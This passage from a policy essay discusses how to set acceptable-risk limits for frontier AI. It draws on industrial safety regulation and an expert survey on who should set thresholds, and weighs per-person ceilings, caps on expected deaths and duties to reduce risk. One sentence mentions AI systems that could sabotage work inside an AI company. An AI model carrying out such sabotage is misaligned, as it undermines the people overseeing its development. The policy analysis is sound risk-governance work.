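Misuse also makes it less clear which harms a company should be responsible for. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have occurred "but for" some action, but a general-purpose model contributes slightly to a vast number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover harm that comes directly from developing, releasing or using a model. Such a limit would include attacks by malicious users but exclude, for example, harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

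Yearly limits suit a chemical plant better than an AI model, which may cause harm long after newer models have replaced it. Developing a biological weapon can take several years, so an assessment that looks only 12 months ahead could miss a resulting attack. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could sabotage work inside an AI company and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The risk of death from such sabotage this year might be close to zero. A limit for AI should therefore cover all the harm a decision could cause, not only the harm in the following year.

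### Who should set the limit

In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation), government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly do both. They know more about their models than any regulator does, but they lose money when a limit delays a release.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts for their views on who should set thresholds of all kinds, including capability thresholds. The experts scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

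| Who should set the thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The experts rejected the arrangement closest to current practice more firmly than any other. They also worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

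The experts gave some support to basing risk thresholds on existing industrial ones (0.61), but they also agreed that industrial thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). They were neutral about basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities (−0.02), although HSE and the ICRP had used such comparisons to defend their figures. An expert who wants to borrow the industrial limits but rejects comparisons with everyday risks would need another justification for those limits.

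The survey took place in September and October 2024, and fewer than half of the invited experts took part. Most invitations went to an OECD network of AI policy experts. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so the scores show which arrangements these experts preferred but not how many wanted thresholds at all.

A panel also needs legal authority, and no national government has it over every AI company. Ministers could judge the risk at Canvey Island tolerable because the island was under their jurisdiction. A government that permits a risky AI model may expose people in countries that had no say. If it forbids the model, a company elsewhere may release a similar one. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not binding itself to its own industry-wide recommendations. It would prefer that third parties oversee all relevant developers and that countries harmonize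 their rules. A company cannot enforce a limit on the whole industry, but it can still state how much risk it thinks the industry should be allowed to impose.

### Parts of the industrial approach that still apply

Industrial regulation sets a ceiling on the risk to each person, whatever the benefits to others. This is one of the features that do not depend on a site boundary, a fixed technology or a particular numerical limit. For AI, the ceiling should cover the combined risk from all companies, since it makes no difference to the victim whose model caused the harm. It would matter most for people in more danger than average, such as those who depend on a poorly defended hospital or power grid.

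A ceiling of one in a million permits 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, so a regulator would need a separate rule for total deaths. An F-N line could serve as a warning, but it has the inconsistencies that Evans and Verlander identified. A simpler rule would cap expected deaths. With a cap of 100 a year for all frontier AI, the chance of extinction could be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per year, and disasters that kill 10,000 people could happen at most once a century on average. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the loss of 8 billion lives could add a stricter limit for extinction.

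Under both rules, each company should state whether its risk figure covers one model or all its models, which harms and years it includes, and what baseline it uses. Companies could do this now, even if their estimates are poor, and it would at least show whether two companies' promises mean the same thing.

The British duty to keep reducing risk also transfers well. In the survey, experts supported an upper limit on risk (1.25), a lower level at which companies need no further safeguards (0.91), and a duty in between to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But the lower level cannot simply be one in a million. At the example plant, 3,000 neighbours each face that risk. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, removing the risk would be worth about £5,000 a year, so HSE has little reason to demand more safeguards. For a one-in-a-million chance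 of extinction, the same calculation gives £13 billion a year, even counting only people alive today. With a proportion factor of ten, companies might have to spend up to £130 billion a year to eliminate it.

Applying this duty does not require a precise calculation of the total risk. British inspectors usually start with good practice and ask an operator why it has not taken a precaution that others use. AI companies' practices already differ enough for that question to be useful. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every point would have scored 54%.
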